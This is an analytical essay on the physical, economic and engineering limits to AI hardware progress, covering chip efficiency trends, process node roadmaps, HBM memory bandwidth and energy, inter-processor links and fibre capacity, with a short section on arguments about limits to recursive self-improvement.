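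Engineers have sometimes got around limits that looked firm. The usual formula for diffraction implies that the 193-nanometre lasers used to print chips can't make features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers still used them for several generations labelled 45 to 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. But forecasts that ignored limits have also failed. The industry's roadmap once forecast 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre generation, but the chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

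Some physical limits apply to computers of any design. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* distinct states per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a similar limit from a computer's mass, and Jacob Bekenstein found the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied such limits to a one-kilogram computer and calculated a maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

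Lloyd's figure is about 34 orders of magnitude above Rubin's 4-bit speed, but reaching it would mean turning all of the computer's mass into energy for computing. A kilogram contains as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in almost three years, and Markov asks how anyone would remove the heat. Even a single transistor runs far below the Margolus–Levitin limit, which would allow it to change state 10¹⁵ times per second with 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is more than 500,000 times the H100's clock speed. It will be a very long time before limits this distant can slow AI progress.

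Markov considers one limit on parallel computing much tighter. In *t* steps, a signal moving at a fixed speed can reach a number of processing units proportional to *t*² on a flat chip. Each unit can do at most *t* steps of work, so the total work is at most proportional to *t*³. Leaving constants aside, a task that takes a single processor 10¹² steps needs at least 10⁴ steps on a flat chip and 10³ in a three-dimensional machine, however many units they have. More efficient switches wouldn't change this, because the limit comes from the time signals take to travel between units.

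### Limits on self-improvement

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that self-improvement must eventually end, because all software needs hardware and physics limits any possible hardware. He gives no figures for how far away the end is, but says that a shortage of matter for building computers is obviously remote. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes this account in reply to the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had also appealed to fundamental limits. The argument rules out infinite progress, but without an estimate of the distance to the limits, it does not rule out an intelligence explosion that goes very far.

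Yampolskiy thinks obstacles in software may be greater. Some problems, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution that more intelligence can't improve. A system might also be unable to test whether its successor is more intelligent than itself, or might pass on small errors that build up over generations. These objections apply less to improving chips, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and power use without being more intelligent than the system that designed it.

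Yampolskiy also offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. But this only shows that "able to solve" can be defined to include problems a program could solve only after rewriting itself. A program that becomes a thousand times more capable by rewriting itself can still do more in a given time than it could before.

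The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall has suggested that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to improve itself, because it couldn't compete with a company such as Intel. On that view, the AI would depend on the chip industry's pace of improvement, however far chips were from the physical limits.

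## Whether processors are still improving

Dettmers claims that the price-performance of AI processors peaked around 2018. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a direct test, because it covers the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to March 2025 and separates gains at a fixed precision from gains that depend on using fewer bits.

| Growth per year | With 16-bit numbers | With each chip's fastest number format |
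|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip | 60% | 77% |
| Price-performance | 36% | 51% |
| FLOP/J | 34% | 51% |

Price-performance continued to improve after 2018. At the estimated growth rate of 36% a year, a dollar bought about six times as much 16-bit computation at the end of the period as at the start. At 29% a year, the low end of the estimate, it bought more than four times as much.

Newer data support this. Epoch AI tracks the chips that companies buy and weights each by the money spent on it. It estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was still going to the H100 and closely related chips. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

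That 49% still includes some gain from lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't raise a chip's score. But Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Blackwell Ultra is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Using 4-bit numbers therefore still raises its score. On Epoch AI's scale, the GB300 version of that chip gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. If its score were based on its 8-bit speed, the figure would be about 1.5, and the older GB200 would be better value at 1.8. The GB200 gives 2.2 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 did in early 2023, which is growth of about 33% a year, close to the supercomputer figure.

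Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, but Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what customers pay, so part of the difference in scores is due to NVIDIA's profit margin. If that margin fell, price-performance would rise without any improvement in the chips.

Estimates of the growth in speed vary more. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put it at 36% a year with 16-bit numbers, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 69% for NVIDIA's fastest data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. The higher figure includes the gains from Tensor Cores, which Rahman counts separately, and from the 16-bit circuits introduced in 2016. Together, these two features gave a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in 16-bit speed.

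Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of NVIDIA's best chips on 64-bit arithmetic peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because NVIDIA now uses the chip space for low-precision arithmetic instead. A physicist whose simulations need 64-bit numbers would therefore have good reason to agree with Dettmers.

### The slowdown in energy efficiency

Energy efficiency at a fixed precision looks weaker in the newest chips than in the supercomputer data. The V100 and A100 figures below come from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025). The Blackwell Ultra figure assumes its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed.

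| Processor | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s | FLOP/J | Growth in FLOP/J per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.125 × 10¹⁵ | 0.36 × 10¹² | |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 0.78 × 10¹² | 30% |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 34% |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 13% |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 9% |

From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency grew by about 12% a year, roughly a third of the earlier rate. Rubin is about 1.8 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra at 16 bits but uses about 1.6 times the power. The supercomputer data end in March 2025, too early to show much of this slowdown.

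Efficiency has grown faster at 8 bits, by 36% a year, from about 2.9 × 10¹² operations per joule on the H100 to 9.7 × 10¹² on Rubin. But much of this growth comes from NVIDIA devoting a larger share of the chip to 8-bit work. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the H100 is only twice as fast. With the H100's ratio, Rubin's 8-bit efficiency would also have grown by only 12% a year. NVIDIA can continue this shift only until few 16-bit circuits are left to reassign.

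Peak arithmetic speed also doesn't capture all progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### Where a decade of gains came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down the company's gains by source. His slides in Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) show that the speed of a single chip at running AI models rose a thousandfold in ten years, from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he extended the comparison to Blackwell, for a total gain of 5,000-fold. The table's figure for the gain from complex instructions up to Blackwell comes from dividing 5,000 by his other figures.

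| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 13 times |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | none | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

**Lower precision** was the largest source of the gain. The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit numbers and Blackwell can use 4-bit ones. Dally counts the move from 32 bits to 8 as a 16-fold gain, using the same square rule as Ho and colleagues. The Next Platform counts it as only a fourfold gain, because the numbers are a quarter as long, and attributes a 100-fold gain to the chip's architecture. In both accounts, smaller transistors and faster clocks contributed only a factor of about 2.5.

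Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that developers had taken most of the easy gains from lowering precision by 2025. Dally still sees some room to use the same number of bits better. He says NVIDIA's 4-bit format achieves the accuracy of a 6-bit one by scaling small groups of numbers separately and clipping extreme values. He also proposes storing numbers as logarithms, which makes multiplication easier but addition harder. One of NVIDIA's test chips reached about 100 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 3.6 times Rubin's headline efficiency. A test chip does far less than a commercial processor, so this figure probably overstates the efficiency of any chip NVIDIA could sell.

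**Complex instructions** can save little more energy. A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. In Dally's example, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5, so overhead uses 95% of the energy. A Tensor Core instruction does 128 operations at once, which takes 110 picojoules, so the same 30 picojoules of overhead is about a fifth of the total. Dally puts the overhead in current chips at 11%, so removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient.

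**Sparsity**, or skipping zeros, can double the speed of NVIDIA's chips if half the numbers in each small group are zeros. A larger speedup would require more zeros, which may make models less accurate. The gain is already smaller on Rubin, where sparsity raises 4-bit speed only from 35 × 10¹⁵ to 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

**Larger packages** can make processors faster again. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, and NVIDIA counts them as one processor. The second piece doubles the speed but also roughly doubles the silicon and the power, so it does little for FLOP/J or price-performance. It also needs more advanced packaging capacity, which AI chips had already nearly used up in 2025.

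**Higher power** also contributed to the gain in speed, though Dally doesn't list it. The K20X used about 220 watts and Blackwell Ultra uses 1,100, about five times as much, so a 5,000-fold gain in speed is about a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Companies can keep raising power as long as they can cool the chips and pay for the electricity.

Blackwell is five times as fast as the H100. Its narrower number format and second piece of silicon account for a factor of four, and everything else for about 1.25. Rubin improved on Blackwell with smaller transistors, more power and more circuits for low-precision arithmetic, without a narrower format or a third large piece of processor silicon.

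Dettmers is therefore largely right that the big gains came from features that designers can add only once. But he got the date wrong, because designers kept finding such features for years after 2018, which is closer to what Moravec expected. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law* that each new NVIDIA processor needs new ideas, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster.

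### Node names and memory cells

Chipmakers name each manufacturing process, or node, after a length such as 5 or 3 nanometres. The name once matched a real dimension on the chip, such as the length of a transistor's gate, but it no longer does. In TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the finest wires repeat about every 23 nanometres.

Dally calls the names of chip manufacturing processes, such as "4 nanometres", "a little bit made up". If the names were literal, going from 28 nanometres to 4 would shrink every dimension sevenfold and fit 49 times as many transistors into the same area. By his account, the spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, which would allow at most a ninefold gain in density. Nothing on the chip shrank sevenfold, though designers have gained some extra density through more compact layouts.

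The magazine Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre node, and has risen since. Performance per dollar kept improving because designers got far more arithmetic out of each transistor.

On-chip memory has become denser more slowly than logic. Caches use SRAM, which normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Designers made logic denser partly by building each gate with fewer or narrower parts, but memory cells were already close to the minimum. Very small transistors also vary randomly, and a cell whose transistors are badly matched can lose its bit. Memory cells are the same size, 0.021 square micrometres, in TSMC's 5-nanometre process and its main 3-nanometre process, while logic is about 1.6 times denser in the newer one. A cache of a given capacity therefore takes up a growing share of each new chip, which supports Dettmers'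 point that memory is crowding out arithmetic. Designers can put some of the cache on a separate, cheaper piece of silicon, as AMD does.

### The manufacturing roadmap

TSMC's next processes promise steady but modest gains. These are the company's own claims, each relative to an earlier process.

| Process | Start of production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
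|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm) | late 2025 | 3 nm | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | about 15% higher |
| A16 (1.6 nm) | announced for late 2026 | improved 2 nm | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 7–10% higher |
| A14 (1.4 nm) | announced for 2028 | 2 nm | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | about 20% higher |

A designer can choose the higher speed or the lower power, but can't have both in full.

N2 introduces gate-all-around transistors. In the previous design, current flows through an upright fin, and the gate that controls it covers three sides of the fin. In the new one, current flows through a stack of thin sheets, and the gate surrounds each of them. This gives the gate better control of the current, so less leaks when the transistor is off and the chip can run at a lower voltage.

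A16 moves the wires that deliver power to the back of the chip. Until now, they have shared the front with the wires that carry signals. Separating them leaves more space for signal wires and shortens the path for power, so less voltage is lost. Intel's 18A process, which entered production in 2025, combines both changes. Intel claims up to 15% more performance per watt and 30% higher density than with its previous process.

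The newest lithography machines still use extreme ultraviolet light but have larger optics. ASML says they can print features 1.7 times smaller, enough for almost three times the density. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process, while TSMC has said it doesn't need them for A14. Each machine costs nearly $400 million, and TSMC can get similar results by exposing the same layer more than once on older machines.

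Chipmakers hope eventually to stack transistors. CMOS circuits use two complementary types of transistor, usually side by side, and Asterisk notes that placing one on top of the other could double the density. ZURB's newsletter *The chips under your AI features just got political* reports that IBM's version could extend the chip roadmap by 10 to 15 years and cut data centres' energy use by up to 70%. A 70% cut would be a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, a small part of Rubin's 130-fold room for improvement at 16 bits. Stacking puts more heat into the same area, which makes cooling harder.

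Moving from TSMC's 3-nanometre process to its A14 process would roughly halve the energy per operation, if TSMC's claims hold for AI processors. The main 3-nanometre process entered production in 2023 and A14 is due in 2028, so this is a gain of 12–15% a year. AI processors may get A14 later than 2028. AMD still plans to use a 2-nanometre process for its MI500 chips in 2027, according to AIMultiple.

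### The forecast of a halt near 0.7 nanometres

An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicted that GPU progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at a top speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores (the units that do the arithmetic) explained almost all of the growth in speed. It assumed that transistors could not shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the scale of a silicon atom. In its model, the number of cores could keep growing for a few years after transistors stopped shrinking, until each core had the minimum number of transistors it needed to work.

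It is too early to say whether the dates were right, but the model used node names for transistor size, a weakness that matters more now than when Epoch AI built it. Epoch AI justified this choice by showing that the names had tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors, though it had little data on newer designs. If names keep shrinking by about 30% at each step, A14 is two steps from 0.7 nanometres. At two or three years a step, the industry would get there between 2032 and 2034, within the forecast's range. But the wires on such a chip would probably still be well over ten nanometres apart, so the names could reach the size of an atom long before the transistors do.

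The model also leaves out Tensor Cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI, and chips with stacked layers. Its ceiling on 32-bit speed is therefore a poor guide to AI performance. Epoch AI cites another estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works.

In Dally's breakdown, smaller transistors contributed only a factor of three to the 5,000-fold gain. If miniaturisation had stopped in 2012 and every other improvement had gone ahead, NVIDIA's chips would still have become more than 1,600 times faster, although some of those improvements needed the extra transistors. A halt around 2030 could matter more, because designers will have used up most of the other large gains by then.

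### How many years the headroom represents

The time needed to use up a given amount of room is

years = ln(room for improvement) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth).

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the growth rate people usually apply. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years and a three-million-fold gain takes 44. The table repeats the calculation with the other measured rates and also covers the 130-fold gap between Rubin and the CMOS limit for 16-bit numbers.

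| Growth in FLOP/J per year | Where the rate comes from | 130-fold | 200-fold | 3-million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | AI supercomputers, fastest number format | 12 years | 13 years | 36 years |
| 40% | Rahman's estimate for leading chips | 14 years | 16 years | 44 years |
| 34% | AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 17 years | 18 years | 51 years |
| 12% | H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 43 years | 47 years | 132 years |

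The first row is too optimistic for any of these gaps, because part of that growth came from using fewer bits.

Choosing between the last two rows is harder. The 34% rate rests on six years of data from many machines, while the 12% rate compares two chips and depends on an approximate power figure for Rubin. NVIDIA also had little reason to improve 16-bit arithmetic once its customers were moving to 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, Rubin has room for a 120-fold improvement, which would take about 16 years at the recent growth rate of 36% a year, but much of that growth came from reassigning circuits.

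Since the H100 came out in 2022, 16-bit efficiency has grown more slowly than the 40% rate. If it had grown that fast, the remaining room for improvement would now be a factor of about 54, instead of 130.

The lower rate also fits what TSMC promises from its next processes. If chips improve only as fast as those processes, with no more large gains from design, going from Rubin to the CMOS limit would take 35 to 43 years. At the past rate Dally gives, a factor of three in 12 years, it would take 53. The times in the three-million-fold column are more speculative at any rate of growth, because engineers would have to replace CMOS to achieve that gain.

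## Memory and network bandwidth

The 130-fold gap between Rubin and the CMOS limit covers only arithmetic. A processor also has to fetch the numbers it works on, and fetching one from memory takes hundreds of times more energy than multiplying it.

### The energy of moving a number

Engineers still quote the energy figures for 45-nanometre chips that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014 in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. Lee and Bruck (2026) restate them in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*. A floating-point operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules, and a read from the on-chip cache took 10 to 100. Reading 64 bits from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules.

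*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives figures for the same generation of chips at two precisions.

| Operation | 16-bit integers (picojoules) | 64-bit floating point (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.62 | 20 |
| Read from on-chip memory of about 4,000 numbers | 8 | 26 |
| Read from on-chip memory of about 32,000 numbers | 11 | 47 |
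| Read from DRAM | 640 | 2,560 |

A DRAM read used 128 times as much energy as a multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and about 1,000 times as much with 16-bit integers. Going from 64 bits to 16 cut the energy of the read 4-fold and the energy of the multiplication 32-fold, partly because integers are simpler to multiply. Lower precision was the largest source of NVIDIA's gains in speed, and it has made data movement a larger share of energy use.

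Memory has since moved closer to the processor. HBM is DRAM stacked in the same package as the processor, so signals travel millimetres instead of centimetres. Lee and Bruck put the energy of a 64-bit read at 250–450 picojoules for HBM and about 1,300 for ordinary memory modules.

The measurements in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) agree with the upper end of that range. In tests of three H200 processors, the memory drew up to 248 watts per processor, about 35% of the processor's power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit, or about 110 for a 16-bit number. Ho and colleagues put a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules, so fetching the number from memory takes about 700 times as much energy as the operation. Sending the number across the chip takes about 64 times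 as much energy as the operation.

Most of the energy used to read memory goes into sending data along wires. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a processor specialised in running AI models, breaks down a reported 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200. Opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 picojoules and the connection to the processor takes 0.25, which leaves almost nine-tenths for wiring within and between the stacked layers. (The total is half of what Olgun and colleagues measured, perhaps because their readings covered more of the memory system.) The same proposal includes a much smaller memory with shorter wires, which would need only 1.45 picojoules per bit and provide five times as much bandwidth per dollar, though each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much. Nobody has built it, but the calculation suggests that HBM uses a good deal more energy than DRAM has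 to.

Lee and Bruck are more pessimistic. They expect that by 2030, moving data will take 3,000 times as much energy as computing, and warn that this could cause AI progress to plateau. They estimate that the ratio is about 1,000 for current hardware, but this assumes ordinary memory modules. With HBM, which AI processors use, the ratio is 190 to 340 by their own figures.

### Arithmetic intensity

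Whether a program has to wait for memory depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches.

Suppose a program multiplies a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, one byte each, by a list of 1,000 numbers. It performs two million operations and moves about a million bytes, so the intensity is about 2 operations per byte. If it multiplies the same table by 100 lists at once, it performs 200 million operations but moves only 1.2 million bytes, because it fetches the table only once, and the intensity rises to about 167.

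The highest speed a processor can reach is

speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

An H200 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it needs an intensity of about 417 operations per byte to run at full speed. It reaches 0.5% of its peak with one list and 40% with 100. Training and prefill resemble the case with many lists, while decode for a single user resembles the case with one.

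Sharing the processor between users doesn't reduce the time spent reading their caches, which can be very large. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calculates that a text of 128,000 tokens would need 618 gigabytes of cache in a model built like GPT-3, more than the 350 gigabytes its parameters take up. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, would need only 43 gigabytes of cache, mostly because groups of its attention heads (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) share cached data. An H200 would still take 9 milliseconds to read those 43 gigabytes for every token it generated.

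DeepSeek's models compress the cache further, to roughly a tenth of its size in the older design. In training, developers can also discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), this can cut memory use up to fivefold for 20% more computation. Changes like these need no new chips, so an AI good at designing models could find more of them even if memory hardware stopped improving.

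### Memory bandwidth against FLOP/s

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted a "memory wall", because processors were improving faster than memory and the gap between two exponentials also grows exponentially. Their prediction largely held over the following decades. Gholami and colleagues found that, over 20 years, every two years the arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 60,000, memory bandwidth by 100, and link bandwidth by 30.

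Part of the gap came from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which Gholami and colleagues credit with more than a tenfold gain. NVIDIA's data-centre processors look quite different when compared at a fixed precision.

| Processor | Year | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit FLOP/s | Operations per byte needed for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.9 | 0.125 × 10¹⁵ | 139 |
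| A100 | 2020 | 2.0 | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3.35 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 299 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 8 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 22 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 182 |

Over nine years, memory bandwidth grew 24-fold, or about 43% a year, while arithmetic speed grew 32-fold. Since the H100, bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI paper with data up to 2023, estimated that bandwidth doubled only every four years.

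Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to keep widening, because NVIDIA's 64-bit speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Since then, 64-bit speed has fallen, but their prediction holds up better for 8-bit arithmetic. At that precision, an H100 needs about 300 users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy during decode, and Rubin needs about 400. Memory is still the bottleneck, but the problem has become only slightly worse in four years.

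### How HBM got faster, and what holds it back

Rubin's memory is 6.6 times as fast as the H100's. The gain is the product of three changes:

- 8 stacks of memory instead of 5 (1.6 times)
- 2,048 data connections per stack instead of 1,024 (2 times)
- about 10.7 gigabits per second on each connection instead of 5.2 (just over 2 times)

The first two will be hard to repeat many times, because the stacks sit along the edges of the processor, where room is limited. Dettmers describes this kind of gain, though he expected better HBM to be one of the few improvements left.

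Rubin uses HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory. The industry body JEDEC approved the HBM4 standard in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and chipmakers have already well exceeded its base speed. Micron began volume shipments in early 2026 at more than 2.8 terabytes per second per stack, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026), and Samsung advertises up to 3.3 terabytes per second. The samples of HBM4E, the next generation, that Samsung shipped in May 2026 reach 3.6 terabytes per second. TrendForce expects NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra to use HBM4E in 2027.

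Power may prove a tighter constraint than space. Memory's power use is its bandwidth times the energy per bit, so faster memory needs more power unless each bit takes less energy. Using a model, Olgun and colleagues estimate that HBM4 uses about 6.7 picojoules per bit at its standard top speed, nearly the same as HBM3E, while Micron claims an improvement of more than 20%. Both may be right, because the model uses the older memory's electrical currents, which leaves out any gains from better manufacturing.

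At 6.7 picojoules per bit, reading Rubin's memory at full speed would take almost 1,200 watts, about two-thirds of the 1,800 watts that NVIDIA assumes for the whole processor. Ma and Patterson's rougher figure of 40 watts for a slower HBM4 stack implies about 540 watts for Rubin's memory. At the same energy per bit, ten times the bandwidth would need 5 to 12 kilowatts for memory alone. Bandwidth can't keep growing at 43% a year for another decade unless the energy per bit falls substantially or AI companies accept processors that use several times more power. Putting memory on top of the processor would shorten the wires but make cooling harder.

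DRAM capacity is growing more slowly than bandwidth. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second, and a smaller capacitor has less charge to lose. Ma and Patterson report that 8-gigabit chips first appeared in 2014 and that a fourfold increase in capacity will take more than ten years, which is growth of less than 15% a year. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years.

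Manufacturers have made up for this by stacking more layers, which is expensive. The prices of HBM bandwidth and capacity both rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, whereas the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025. TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra to have 384 gigabytes of HBM, a third more than Rubin.

In 2026, even ordinary memory became expensive. The International Energy Agency, as cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, dates the HBM shortage to 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. HBM and ordinary memory share the same factories, and Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as one of ordinary memory. When AI companies order more HBM, less memory is left for phones and computers. Ma and Patterson note that prices of all types of memory surged.

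Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year, while the bandwidth of a single NVIDIA processor has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Most of the growth in total bandwidth comes from buying more processors, and it can't continue at this pace during a memory shortage.

### Links between processors and between racks

*AI+HW 2035* (2026) expects that as models spread over more processors, the delay, bandwidth and coordination of the links between processors will largely determine performance. *Co-Fabric* (2026) treats slow links as an extension of the memory wall, because a processor sits idle whether it is waiting for data from another processor or from its own memory.

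NVIDIA's links have improved at nearly the same pace as its memory.

| Connection | About ten years ago | Newest | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to its own memory | 0.73 TB/s (P100, 2016) | 22 TB/s (Rubin, 2026) | 41% |
| Processor to other processors nearby | 0.16 TB/s (P100, 2016) | 3.6 TB/s (Rubin, 2026) | 37% |
| One network port between racks | 0.1 terabits/s (2015) | 0.8 terabits/s (2025) | 23% |

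The second row counts traffic in both directions, as NVIDIA does. It understates the progress, because the P100's links connected eight processors in one box, while Rubin's connect 72 in a rack.

Bandwidth drops sharply with distance. A Rubin processor can read 22 terabytes per second from its own memory, but it can send only 1.8 to other processors in its rack and about 0.2 to other racks through two network ports. Developers therefore divide a model so that the parts that exchange the most data share a rack. A larger rack helps because more processors can exchange data at the in-rack speed.

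Copper cables connect the processors in these racks. They are cheap and reliable, but they lose more of the signal as its speed increases, and at current speeds they work over only a metre or two. This limits the size of a copper-connected rack. Longer connections need optical fibre.

### Shannon's limit and long-distance fibre

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information without errors:

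*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the spectrum the signal uses, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power.

Capacity grows logarithmically with signal power, so extra power adds little. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth can carry at most 6.7 bits per second. Doubling the signal power raises this to 7.7, a gain of 15%. Doubling the original capacity would take about 102 times the original power.

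Dividing the power between parallel channels works much better. Two channels that each get half of the original power carry 5.7 bits per second per hertz each, or 11.3 together, which is 70% more than one channel carries with the same total signal power. Strong signals are also a problem in fibre because intense light slightly changes how the glass bends light. Signals at different wavelengths then begin to distort each other, and beyond a certain power the capacity falls.

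Commercial fibre equipment is already very close to Shannon's limit. Engineers commonly put the gap at one or two decibels, so the equipment needs about 1.3 to 1.6 times the signal power that a perfect system would. In the example above, closing a 1.6-fold gap would raise capacity by only about 10%.

Laboratory records show the same thing. In 2011 researchers at NEC sent about 102 terabits per second through a single ordinary fibre core, and in 2024 a team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) reached 402. Both experiments carried about 11 bits per second per hertz, counting both polarisations of light. The fourfold gain came from using more spectrum, about 37.6 terahertz instead of 9. Engineers can't repeat this increase many times, because ordinary glass is transparent enough for long distances only over a limited range of wavelengths.

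Engineers can increase a fibre's capacity by adding cores. In 2025 NICT and Sumitomo Electric sent 1,020 terabits per second over 1,808 kilometres through a 19-core fibre no thicker than a standard one. Undersea cables already use a simpler version of this method, adding more fibres to each cable. The transatlantic cable MAREA, which entered service in 2018, has eight pairs of fibres and a design capacity of 160 terabits per second. Meta's newer Anjana cable has 24 pairs and a capacity of 480 terabits per second. Each pair carries 20 terabits per second in both cables, so all of the gain came from the extra fibres.

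Shannon's limit doesn't cap the total bandwidth between two places, because engineers can add more fibres or cores. Sending more data through the same glass made each bit cheaper, but each added fibre or core needs its own transmitters, receivers and usually amplifiers. Costs therefore rise almost in step with capacity unless that equipment also gets cheaper.

One fibre pair is still fast enough for many purposes. At 20 terabits per second, a company could copy a model with a trillion one-byte parameters across the Atlantic in 0.4 seconds.

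### Optical links in the chip package

Inside a data centre, the harder problem is getting data from the chip into the fibre. A network switch normally sends electrical signals across its circuit board to a plug-in module at the front, which converts them to light. The signals weaken so much on the way that the module needs a chip to restore them, and that chip uses a lot of power. In a data centre with hundreds of thousands of processors, these modules can use tens of megawatts.

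With co-packaged optics, the manufacturer puts the converter in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels millimetres to centimetres and needs much less restoring. NVIDIA says this cuts the power used by a connection carrying 1.6 terabits per second from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to under 6. At that level, sending a bit to the other end of a building takes about as much energy as reading it from an H200's memory.

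So far, companies have used the method mainly in network switches. Broadcom began delivering a 102.4-terabit-per-second switch that uses it to early customers in October 2025, and NVIDIA scheduled its first for early 2026. The processors in Rubin's racks still communicate over copper. If optical converters become cheap and reliable enough to put beside every processor, a group of processors joined by fast links could extend well beyond one rack. Reliability is a concern because a technician can replace a plug-in module in minutes, while a fault inside the package may require replacing the whole switch or processor.

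### Latency

Spending more on wires, fibres and power can keep increasing bandwidth, but it can't reduce latency below the time light takes to travel the distance.

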